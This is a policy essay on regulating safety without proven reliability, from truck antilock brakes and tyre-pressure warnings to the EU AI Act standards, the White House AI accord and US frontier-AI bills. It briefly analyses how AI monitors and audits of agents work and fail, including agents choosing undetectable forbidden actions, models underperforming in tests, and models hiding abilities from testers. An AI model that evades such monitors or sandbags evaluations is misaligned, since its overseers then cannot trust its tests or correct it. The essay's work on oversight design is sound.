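The requirement that instruments decide the result is harder to meet. A program can check whether an agent deleted a file, but people may disagree about whether a reply would help a poisoner. A second AI model can grade the replies, and its grades may be fairly repeatable if nobody changes the model, but they could be consistently wrong. Under Miller's looser definition, a committee could probably use trained graders with written instructions, and it could measure how often they agree.

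### How antilock brakes came back

After the 1978 decision, NHTSA collected the kind of evidence the court had found missing. Many European and Australian truck operators already used antilock brakes, and a 1987 study of their experience estimated one or two component failures per 1,000 European vehicles each month. Between 1988 and 1993, NHTSA followed 200 American tractors and 50 trailers with antilock brakes, along with 123 vehicles without them. NHTSA described this as the largest programme of its kind in the world.

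The 200 tractors covered almost 40 million miles in the two-year reliability study. Nineteen antilock components failed, or about four per 1,000 tractors a month. NHTSA said this was within the range it had predicted from the European figures, but it was twice the upper European estimate. The tractors had 421 antilock faults from ordinary use, about three-quarters of which needed only an inspection or an adjustment. NHTSA counted one fault that weakened a truck's braking, and the driver was still able to stop. Over the same period, mechanics repaired or replaced the tractors' ordinary brake parts 580 times.

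The American Trucking Associations, which represents haulage companies, thought the study had missed many faults and cited a member company that recorded six to thirteen times as many repairs. The delivery company UPS said the antilock warning lamp was lit on 40 per cent of a sample of its new vehicles when they arrived from the factory. NHTSA replied that the companies might be counting minor adjustments as repairs, but it had not seen all their records.

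Whether the brakes kept working depended heavily on maintenance. At the end of the programme, 97 per cent of the tractors had working antilock brakes in the 13 fleets that still maintained them. In the three fleets that had stopped, the brakes had failed on two-thirds of the tractors, as high a rate as field checks found in the 1970s.

However, a failed device now did much less harm. The 1995 rule did not force manufacturers to fit the very strong brakes of the 1970s, so a truck whose antilock device failed usually braked like a truck without one. *H* in the formula above therefore fell close to zero, and the rule could make roads safer even if many devices were out of order.

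The rule also made faults harder to ignore. Every truck needed a lamp in the cab that warned of faults in its own antilock system, and any truck that could tow a trailer needed a second lamp for the trailer's system. For eight years, new trailers also had to carry an outside lamp that the driver of an older truck could see in the mirror. The system had to store a record of any fault until the next start, and manufacturers could not fit a switch to disable the lamps.

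The trucking association also asked for requirements on the durability and reliability of antilock devices, including resistance to corrosion and electromagnetic interference. NHTSA refused, saying its fleet study had already shown the devices to be reliable. The rule therefore set no maximum failure rate. Regulators relied on the evidence they had already gathered and on drivers to notice later faults.

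This time NHTSA explicitly required antilock brakes, from March 1997 for tractors and a year later for trailers and other trucks. NHTSA's *Stopping Distance Requirements for Vehicles Equipped With Air Brake Systems* (1995) reinstated limits on stopping distances from 60 mph at the same time. William Washington, who had a mechanical alternative to electronic antilock brakes, argued in court that NHTSA had no power to prescribe a design. The Tenth Circuit upheld the antilock rule, partly because the rule defined antilock brakes mainly by what they had to do.

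Antilock brakes reduced crashes, but by less than NHTSA had expected. Its engineers had studied German crash reports and concluded that the brakes would prevent nearly 9 per cent of tractor-trailer crashes. *The Effectiveness of ABS in Heavy Truck Tractors and Trailers* (Allen, 2010) compared the crashes of tractors built before and after the requirement began, adjusted for the tractors' age, and estimated the reduction at 3 per cent. Jackknifing fell sharply. Fatal crashes fell by about 2 per cent, but this could have been chance, and in fatal crashes tractors with antilock brakes ran into the vehicle ahead more often.

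NHTSA estimated that heavy tractor-trailers were involved in about 168,000 crashes in 1992. If every tractor had been fitted with the later kind of antilock brakes, a 3 per cent reduction would have prevented about 5,000 of them. That is a rough estimate of how many preventable crashes a year's delay allowed by then, but the devices of 1975 would probably have prevented far fewer.

### Waiting for better tyre-pressure warnings

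Soft tyres lengthen stopping distances and can burst. In January 1981 NHTSA asked for comments on requiring devices that would warn drivers of low pressure. One type measured the pressure inside each tyre and sent the reading to the dashboard. The other was a red signal that stuck out from the tyre's valve when the pressure was low. In August NHTSA dropped the idea because it considered the dashboard devices too expensive and the valve signals too inaccurate.

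Better devices appeared over the next two decades, though no federal rule required them. During the 1990s NHTSA received complaints that the tread was separating from Firestone tyres on Ford Explorers, and in 2000 the two companies recalled more than 14 million tyres. Congress responded in November of that year with a law that gave NHTSA one year to write a rule requiring a warning when "a tire is significantly under inflated". In February 2001 an NHTSA survey of about 10,000 vehicles found that more than a quarter had at least one tyre 25 per cent or more below the recommended pressure.

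NHTSA could choose between two new technologies. Direct systems had a pressure sensor in every wheel. Indirect systems used the wheel-speed sensors of a car's antilock brakes to detect soft tyres, which have a smaller radius and so turn faster. Most indirect systems added the speeds of the right front and left rear wheels and compared the total with the total for the other two wheels. One soft tyre raised one total and turned on the warning lamp, but two equally soft front tyres raised both totals by the same amount, so the lamp stayed off. NHTSA found that indirect systems would have warned drivers in only about half the cases of seriously soft tyres in its survey.

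The 2002 rule still let carmakers use indirect systems, at least until late 2006. The Second Circuit's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Mineta* (2003) reports NHTSA's estimates of the yearly effects once every car had a system.

| | Strict requirement only | Indirect systems also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented per year | 124 | 79 |
| Injuries prevented or reduced per year | 8,722 | 5,176 |
| Net cost per vehicle | $53.87 | $44.13 |

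NHTSA also worried about false assurance. In another survey, 65 per cent of drivers said they would be much less concerned about checking their tyres if the car had a warning system. NHTSA responded by requiring carmakers to say in the owner's manual that an indirect system might miss about half the cases.

Three consumer and safety groups sued NHTSA, and in August 2003 the Second Circuit struck down the rule. The court held that Congress had required a warning whenever a tyre was soft, which plainly included cases where two were. It also found that NHTSA had not explained why saving less than $10 a car justified the extra deaths and injuries. NHTSA had argued that the weaker option would give manufacturers time to innovate, but the judges replied that it would also let manufacturers keep selling existing systems without improving them. They did accept a three-year phase-in, because suppliers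 could not equip 16 million vehicles a year at once.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many deaths resulted from waiting after 1981, but the figure of 124 deaths a year allows a rough upper limit. If a rule had taken effect in 1985 and cars with good warning systems had gradually replaced all the others by 2000, the number of deaths prevented would have risen from zero to 124 a year, for a total of about 930 over the 15 years. The actual number was probably much smaller, because the devices of 1981 were expensive or inaccurate and a rule might not have improved them quickly. NHTSA could have reduced it by reviewing the technology every few years, instead of returning to it only shortly before Congress acted.

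### Compelling and restricting

Standard No. 121 in effect forced haulage companies to buy a device whose reliability nobody had established. If such a device makes people less safe, the rule has caused the harm, and the people at risk cannot refuse the device. A regulator should therefore have good evidence that a device is better than what it replaces before requiring it.

A standard that restricts an unproven device needs much less evidence about that device. The 60-minute rule for twin-engine aircraft may have been stricter than necessary. If so, it wasted airlines' and passengers' time and money, but it did not force anyone to rely on a bad engine. Restrictions can still lead to deaths if they keep people from using something better, such as dictation software that makes fewer dose errors than a hospital's typists.

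Most AI standards limit where companies may use a model or set conditions for releasing it. They do not require a hospital, for example, to replace its staff with AI. Trucking companies objected that antilock brakes were not yet reliable, which was a strong argument against a rule that made them buy the brakes. If an AI system is not yet reliable, that is a reason to restrict it.

However, some AI standards require particular safeguards, which may also be unproven. For example, a rule might require a second AI model to monitor an agent and block dangerous actions. If the monitor misses half of them and staff stop checking because they trust it, the company may be less safe than before. Before requiring such a monitor, a committee should have it tested in real companies, as NHTSA tested antilock brakes in real fleets, and find out what protection is left when the monitor fails.

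## The European AI Act and its delayed technical standards

When European legislators passed the AI Act in 2024, they made reliability a legal duty for some AI systems and left committees to work out how to measure it. By contrast, after the Chrysler ruling, American regulators could make carmakers develop a new safety device only if the regulators already had a sound test for it.

The duty applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as AI that scores exams, sorts job applications, rates people's credit or assists in robotic surgery. Under Article 15, such a system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its life. Robustness here means coping with errors, faults and unexpected inputs, for example through backup or fail-safe plans.

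According to *Recital 74*, in the Act's preamble, what counts as appropriate depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The provider, usually the company that sells the system under its own name, must declare the expected performance in the instructions for use. Neither the article nor the recital gives a number. Legislators had good reason to leave it out, since one figure could hardly suit both exam marking and surgery, but somebody still has to decide what level of performance is good enough.

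### Presumption of conformity

Since 1985, EU product laws have set general requirements and left the technical detail to standards bodies. In February 2026 the European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first requests a standard, which for the AI Act comes from CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies that bring together national standards organisations from 34 countries. Officials check the finished text against the law, and if they are satisfied, the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

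The law then presumes that a provider who follows the listed standard meets the Act's requirements, but only those the standard covers. The provider doesn't have to prove from scratch that its approach is adequate, though an authority can still show that its system breaks the law. Using the standard is voluntary.

Commission officials assess draft standards against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. It requires reproducible tests, objectively verifiable results and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. The Sixth Circuit set similar requirements for NHTSA's crash-test dummy, but European providers must obey the law even if no standard passes.

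### The main drafts at the end of 2026

In May 2023 the Commission asked for the AI standards by April 2025. In June 2025 it updated the request and extended the deadline to August. The drafting committee, JTC 21, missed both dates, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By late October 2026 the Commission had listed one standard.

The dates in the table come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

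| Standard | Progress | Pass level for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Adopted 12 July 2026, in force as a listed standard from 14 October 2026 | None, because it covers the provider's organisation |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Out for comment from 7 May 2026, publication forecast for 30 March 2027 | None, because providers set their own criteria |
| Accuracy (prEN 18229-4) | Project begun 4 August 2026 | None announced |
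| Robustness | Originally in a joint draft with accuracy, no separate part announced | None announced |

BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that the quality management standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which concerns how a provider runs its organisation. Adam Leon Smith points out in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" here means compliance. A company that follows the standard gains no presumption that, for example, its exam software marks accurately, though advertisements could easily obscure this.

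The risk management draft covers the AI system itself. A provider must identify how the system could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, reduce the risks and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so the provider must set objective criteria for that decision and justify the level it chooses.

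The missing number does not prove that AI is too immature for a standard. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, contains almost the same sentence, and manufacturers have used it for years. But the maker of a heart monitor can find numerical limits in other standards, such as a limit on the current that may leak into a patient, whereas a provider of exam-marking software has no equivalent.

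JTC 21 began a joint draft of the accuracy and robustness standard in May 2025, which DIN describes as high-level requirements with a method for fitting them to particular uses. By July 2026, Portail Qualité listed parts on logging, transparency and human oversight, but none on accuracy or robustness. Accuracy returned in August as a separate project. According to its abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the project will provide terminology, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector, so it seems unlikely to set a pass level for exam marking or surgery.

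### Why the standards are late

The standards are delayed partly because measurement methods are immature. Researchers use "robustness" for several different properties, and the right test depends on where a system will work and what might disturb it. ISO/IEC guidance on using statistical methods to test the robustness of neural networks is still a draft. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* was a public call for experts to help write this part of the European standards.

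CEN and CENELEC also adopted the quality management standard late, more than 14 months after the first deadline. Measurement problems cannot explain this delay, because an auditor can check whether a company keeps proper records without knowing how to measure a model's accuracy.

The consensus procedure also takes time, so in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional shortcut, described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If a draft wins enough support when the national members comment on it, the two bodies can publish it without a final vote and deal with the comments in the next version. This gets a standard out sooner, but with some faults that reviewers have already pointed out. However, the first draft to reach the comment stage, on quality management, did so only at the end of October 2025, after both deadlines had passed.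 JTC 21 had therefore lost most of the time while writing the drafts, before national voting could delay them.

Disagreements over content caused much of the delay. ISO and IEC had already published a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023, and the Commission considered whether it would satisfy Article 17 of the Act. It decided that the meaning of "risk" in the standard was too different from its meaning in the Act. The draft European standard on risk management covers harm to people and excludes risks to organisations, such as lost sales.

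In September 2024, seven months before the original deadline, JTC 21 also declined to write its risk management and trustworthiness standards jointly with ISO and IEC. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), a trade union newsletter on the committee's work, attributes this to the specificities of the European context. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. These disputes explain the overall delay better than measurement problems do, since they also affected the management standards.

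### Industry pressure and the Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the committee. The European Commission replied that the work needs industry's technical expertise, and cited a questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. The questionnaire is weak evidence because the Commission holds no official figures and cannot see who employs the experts. An "independent" may be a consultant with industry clients.

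Companies have lobbied openly over the law itself. UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates Siemens chair’s appointment as AI envoy*, relaying a Politico Europe report, names Siemens among the main supporters of removing products covered by EU machinery rules from the Act. There is no public evidence that companies deliberately slowed the standards, and many would benefit from getting a presumption of conformity sooner. But JTC 21 does not publish its agendas or minutes, so outsiders can't rule out deliberate delay.

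The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more, but she still wanted the procedure to be more open. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, she asked the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

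The Commission holds that the public has a right to see listed standards, because they form part of EU law, but not drafts or minutes, which have no legal effect. If a finished standard lets each provider choose its own pass level for reliability, readers who see only the final text cannot tell whether the experts thought a common level was impossible or companies persuaded them not to set one.

### Regulation 2026/1744

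In November 2025 the Commission proposed to link the start of the high-risk duties to the readiness of standards and other support. Parliament and the member states' governments replaced this link with fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026. The first high-risk duties would otherwise have applied six days later.

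The table uses the European Parliament's timeline. For regulated products, it also uses the three-year transition that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, described in 2024.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as exam scoring and recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

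The Commission's proposal resembled the presupposition argument, since it would have delayed the duties until providers had an agreed way to meet them. But slow committee work would then have postponed the law, giving any company that wanted a postponement a reason to delay the standards. Fixed dates remove that incentive, though the duties may now start before the standards are ready.

The accuracy standard looks likely to miss the first new date. The quality management standard took about eleven and a half months from the start of comments to its listing. At that pace, JTC 21 would have to send out an accuracy draft by about 18 December 2026 for the Commission to list it in time, and the project began only in August. The risk management standard has more time. If CEN and CENELEC publish it in March 2027 as forecast, and the Commission again takes three months to list it, providers will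 have it by about the end of June.

### Complying without a standard

A provider whose duties begin before a standard exists must still meet Article 15, but without the presumption of conformity. The Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" as a substitute. In its February reply, the Commission said it was not planning any, but that it might issue guidance and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published two non-binding guides for use in the meantime, *Accuracy guideline* and *Robustness guideline*. Providers assess their own systems for most uses in Annex III, but Article 43 requires an outside body to assess biometric systems, such as face recognition, if there is no standard to apply.

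Suppose a company sells software that marks school essays. It could collect essays that experienced examiners have already marked and count how often the software gives a different grade. If the true rate is about 4 per cent, the company needs around 1,500 essays to estimate it to within one percentage point. It could justify that rate by showing that two examiners disagree on 6 per cent of essays. It would also have to check groups of pupils separately, because a good average could hide poor marking of those who write in a second language. The company would then declare the results in its instructions and keep the evidence for inspectors.

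All this is feasible now. But a competitor could count only errors of two grades or more and declare a rate of 1 per cent. Its software would look four times better even if it were worse, and a school would have no way to compare the two. An inspector who thought either figure was too high would have no agreed limit to cite.

A test-method standard would make results comparable without setting a pass mark. If two companies had to test their essay-marking programs on the same kind of essays and count errors in the same way, schools could compare the programs. JTC 21 is already drafting evaluation methods for computer vision, and regulators could later use results from such methods to set a defensible pass mark.

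Legislators could have staged the duties in a similar order. Providers can keep logs, give a person the power to intervene and declare test results without an agreed pass level, but "an appropriate level of accuracy" is hard to enforce evenly without one. Regulation 2026/1744 instead postponed the high-risk requirements together. Its supporters can point out that the standards for logging and human oversight were also unfinished, and that companies prefer to prepare for one set of rules at a time. But for 16 months, providers of exam-marking software will not have to meet even the duties that do not depend on a pass level.

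## Standards for the most capable AI models in 2026

Developers of frontier models do not claim to know how often their models will fail in real use, but governments and companies are writing rules for these models. Most rules already in force require developers to follow a process or report what goes wrong, and allow each developer to choose its own pass mark.

### Europe's code of practice

Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties under the AI Act since August 2025. No European technical standard covers those duties yet. Independent experts instead wrote a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act.

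The code's safety chapter applies to the most powerful models. A developer has to assess whether its model could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, carry out serious cyberattacks or manipulate people on a large scale, and whether people could lose control of it. For each danger, the developer defines levels of risk, usually by what the model can do, and states in advance which levels it will accept. If the model exceeds the accepted levels, the developer has to reduce the risk before going ahead. It also reports to the Commission's AI Office before release and after serious incidents.

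This makes the code a process standard with reporting duties. One developer might refuse to release a model that gives a biology graduate significant help in growing a dangerous virus, while another might refuse only if the model could guide someone with no training. Both could comply if they justified their choices. The code can be applied without assuming that a model is reliable, but it depends on the developer's tests to show which level the model has reached. If a model performed worse in tests than in real use, the developer would assign it too low a level.

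Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act, but it can show compliance in another way. Kaplan's complaint has some merit, since legislators never voted on the code's details. But regulators will find it harder to compare Meta's models with others if Meta assesses them by its own method.

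### State laws in America

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three states' laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The dates in the table come from Tam, in *United States*.

| State | Date | Main duties | Kind of requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | Process and reporting |
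| New York | In force from January 2027 | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Process and reporting |
| Illinois | Audits begin in 2028 | An independent auditor checks compliance every year | Process, with outside conformity assessment |

California's law, as enacted in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers have to explain how they decide whether a model could pose such a risk. The law therefore specifies the amount of harm but does not limit its probability. One developer could accept a yearly chance of one in 1,000, and another a chance of one in a million, and neither would break the law by doing so.

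The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. A company that promises less is less likely to be fined, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the promises vague. Publishing the frameworks partly offsets this incentive, because customers and journalists can compare them.

Illinois's auditors will be able to determine whether a developer ran the tests it promised to run, but a clean audit would not show that those tests could detect a dangerous model.

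Incident reports require no assumption that models are reliable. In its October 2026 guidance on incidents, NIST likewise expects AI agents to sometimes act outside their instructions. But calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how much a model is used. A developer that reports four incidents may have a safer model than one that reports two, if its customers use it ten times as much. Researchers had this problem with driverless cars because only Waymo published the miles its cars had driven. A state could avoid it by requiring developers to report how many tasks their agents carry out, along with the incidents.

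### Britain and the definition of acceptable risk

Britain has no comparable law. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports that the government had not introduced such legislation by October 2026. The government had obtained new powers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them.

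The government relies instead on the AI Security Institute, which tests models before and after release. In October the institute issued a statement on practices that could later become standards. Process standards usually develop in this order, since they tend to record what competent organisations already do. On 18 November a House of Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which deals with how to define acceptable risk.

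Parliament could define acceptable risk before anyone knew how to measure it. It could, for example, accept no more than one chance in 10,000 per year that a given model would cause an accident killing more than 50 people. No test could show that a general-purpose agent met this limit, but a developer would have to publish and defend its own estimate, and critics could point to the weakest step in the reasoning. Without a number, a developer can call a risk "low" and critics can call it "high" even when they agree on its probability.

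### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding".

Each company promised four layers of control. Its engineers monitor what its models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into computer systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. The promised result, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, is public confidence "that the technology is operating as intended".

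The accord therefore sets out a process, on the premise that enough supervision can make up for not knowing whether a model is reliable. The phrase "as intended" is clear enough for break-ins, since a model either entered a system without permission or did not. It is much less clear for alignment, which is roughly whether a model pursues the aims its developers want it to pursue. An auditor can't check alignment until the company has written down what would count as a failure, which is David Manheim's point about missing requirements.

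The original document was one page long and contained no dates. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on some dates, which the White House published that evening. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement, and Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) lists the commitments.

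| What each company should have | By |
|---|---|
| Its own staff assigned to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| A published plan, with dates, for its technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Minimum standards of its own for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| A meeting of independent directors about whether it is keeping to the accord (an aim only) | End of January 2027 |

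The auditors arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to audit against. This could be useful, because an auditor who reads a draft can warn the company that a particular promise will be impossible to check. But it also lets a company find out what its auditor will accept and set its minimum standard to match. The companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Each company writes its own minimum, so there may soon be six. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not specify a single testing method. The companies seem to recognise the gap. According to TNOnline's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* (2026), they agreed in December to coordinate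 through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, and stressed the importance of developing standards for auditing their internal controls.

### What an outside auditor can find out

An auditor could measure how well some of these controls work now. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and attempt something forbidden in one task out of 10,000, or 100 times a day. The auditor secretly stages 300 forbidden actions, and the company's monitoring program catches them all. By the rule of three, the program misses less than about 1 per cent of forbidden actions, so on average at most about one attempt a day gets past it.

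This result holds only if the staged actions are as hard to spot as the real ones. A capable agent trying to avoid detection might choose actions the auditor had not thought of. Whether the result is acceptable also depends on how much harm the agent could do. One undetected action a day may be tolerable if the worst an agent can do is read the wrong file, but not if it can copy itself to another company's computers.

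The worst harms are much harder to check for. Suppose a developer says its model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. An auditor might agree, but only because the model is not yet capable enough to do such harm, and might also find the developer's monitoring weak. Readers would learn more from a report that explained this than from a pass-or-fail certificate. But the report would not establish that the model was aligned. The auditor would also have to make the argument again for each more capable model, and at some point it might no longer hold.

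Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, wants audits for all developers of frontier models. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Purser says that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because it becomes harder to understand why they act as they do. This is a better argument for starting audits now than for not relying on them, because auditors can still check some of their methods against models that people partly understand.

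### Making the test prove itself first

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis published a plan for a body that would go further than checking a company's controls and test the models themselves for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for deception and other risks from agents. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. AI companies would pay for the body, but most of its board members would be independent technical experts.

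At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The review would become mandatory only after it was "shown to be effective and robust", Hassabis said, according to the news site TechCentral. Every frontier model would then have to pass before release in the United States, including foreign models and those with published weights. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

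Hassabis's plan contains a version of the presupposition argument, but it requires the test, not the model, to be proven first. Similarly, the Sixth Circuit ruled that NHTSA could require an airbag that nobody had perfected, but only once it had a sound crash-test dummy. This order makes sense for a compulsory test, because a bad test would keep harmless models off the market and certify dangerous ones.

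This requirement may be very hard to meet, though. A test's miss rate can be measured only on models that have the dangerous ability, and there are few frontier models. Even if a test found the ability in all five models that had it, its miss rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, because a test with that miss rate would find all five about 5 per cent of the time ((1 − 0.45)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.05). Researchers can get more trials by training models to hide a known ability and asking testers to find it. With 60 such models and no misses, the upper limit falls to about 5 per cent, provided that an ability a model was trained to hide is no easier to find than one it hides without such training.

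Hassabis did not say who would decide that the test was good enough, or by when. Until that decision, developers could release models that had failed the test. A developer who expected to fail would therefore benefit from doubts about the test, much as companies that wanted a delay would have benefited from slow standards under the Commission's first proposal for the AI Act. A fixed date for the decision would reduce the incentive to prolong those doubts, as would a temporary rule requiring developers to publish the result and explain why they are releasing the model.

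Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects to having a voluntary stage. He says that "voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard", and that international bodies on banking and money laundering succeeded because countries that ignored them faced real consequences. His definition is too narrow, since most standards are voluntary, but his examples suggest that a frontier developer under commercial pressure will need a stronger incentive than prestige to hold back a model.

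The plan also would not stop a government from acting outside the agreed procedure, as the American government did when it restricted new models that summer. TechCentral points out that the government would keep the export powers it used. Hassabis also did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. If one of them had already published a model's weights, a failed test would come too late to prevent the model's release.

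### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since planned their own body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites a report in The Information that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In December the companies in the White House accord were coordinating through the Frontier Model Forum, which suggests the new body was not yet ready to take over that work.

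The authority would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The testing standards could become a test-method standard, which frontier AI badly lacks. Certifying auditors would be a form of accreditation and answer one of the questions the White House accord leaves open.

The three companies originally wanted federal oversight but went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the administration. They have not explained what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules.

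This arrangement is easy to criticize as self-regulation, since the companies would pay for the body that certified their auditors. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026) reports that Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said the same of large technology companies in May. Senator Elizabeth Warren told AP that Nvidia's conduct over its chip sales shows why technology executives cannot police themselves.

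These objections are strongest for pass marks, where every member gains if the mark is low, and weaker for test methods. If the authority publishes a method, outside researchers can run it on the same models and report whether small changes alter the result. They could not if the companies kept the method secret to stop developers from training models to pass it. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the procedure and the old questions and keep only the current questions private.

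Secrecy is already a problem with the government's own review. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House in September to publish its voluntary framework for testing frontier models.

### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier models, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Under each bill, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system of evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models.

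| Bill | Who tests the models | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet safety standards set by the government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

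The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these proposals with sponsors from both parties, who released an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It comes closest to a performance standard, but Congress would leave the hardest part, writing the standard, to the regulator, as European legislators left committees to define "an appropriate level of accuracy". The important difference is that, until the standard is written, the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Evaluators would also test models before a company used them internally, so the rules would cover models that are never sold.

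Other parts of the bill need no measure of reliability. The regulator could limit how fast models' capabilities grow, or what developers put into developing them, and could require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Like staged permission for twin-engine aircraft, such limits give people time to find out how one model behaves before the next arrives. Somebody must still measure capability, and a model can improve quickly at one dangerous skill while its average score hardly changes.

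The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Liability works even when the failure rate is unknown, because the developer pays for each failure and so has a reason to estimate the rate. It works badly for the largest harms, because even a very rich company could not pay for the damage from a pandemic, just as many steamboat owners could not have paid for the damage from an explosion.

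Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, although the power to order an emergency halt would start almost immediately. A developer who released a model every three months would release six in that time. The delay would give the regulator time to write and try its tests, but Congress could require incident reports and access for evaluators much sooner, since neither depends on a finished test.

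The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. The system's value would depend on whether the regulator published its licensing criteria. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness. If the government can block a dangerous model but no binding standard defines "dangerous", developers will have to guess what officials want, as they did in the summer.

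As first introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also have barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the act's sponsors, now wants to keep state laws that give people stronger protection. This would leave Illinois free to run its audits, and other states could see whether the audits find anything.

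### A bill that assumes models will go wrong

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require companies to keep the ability to stop or shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

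The shutdown requirement is for a protective function, so it does not depend on the model being reliable. The off switch has to be independent of the model, as in the reactor. The bill also assumes that shutting down is safe. This is true for most chatbots, but by the time a hospital or power grid relies on such a system, its operator will need a plan for working without it.

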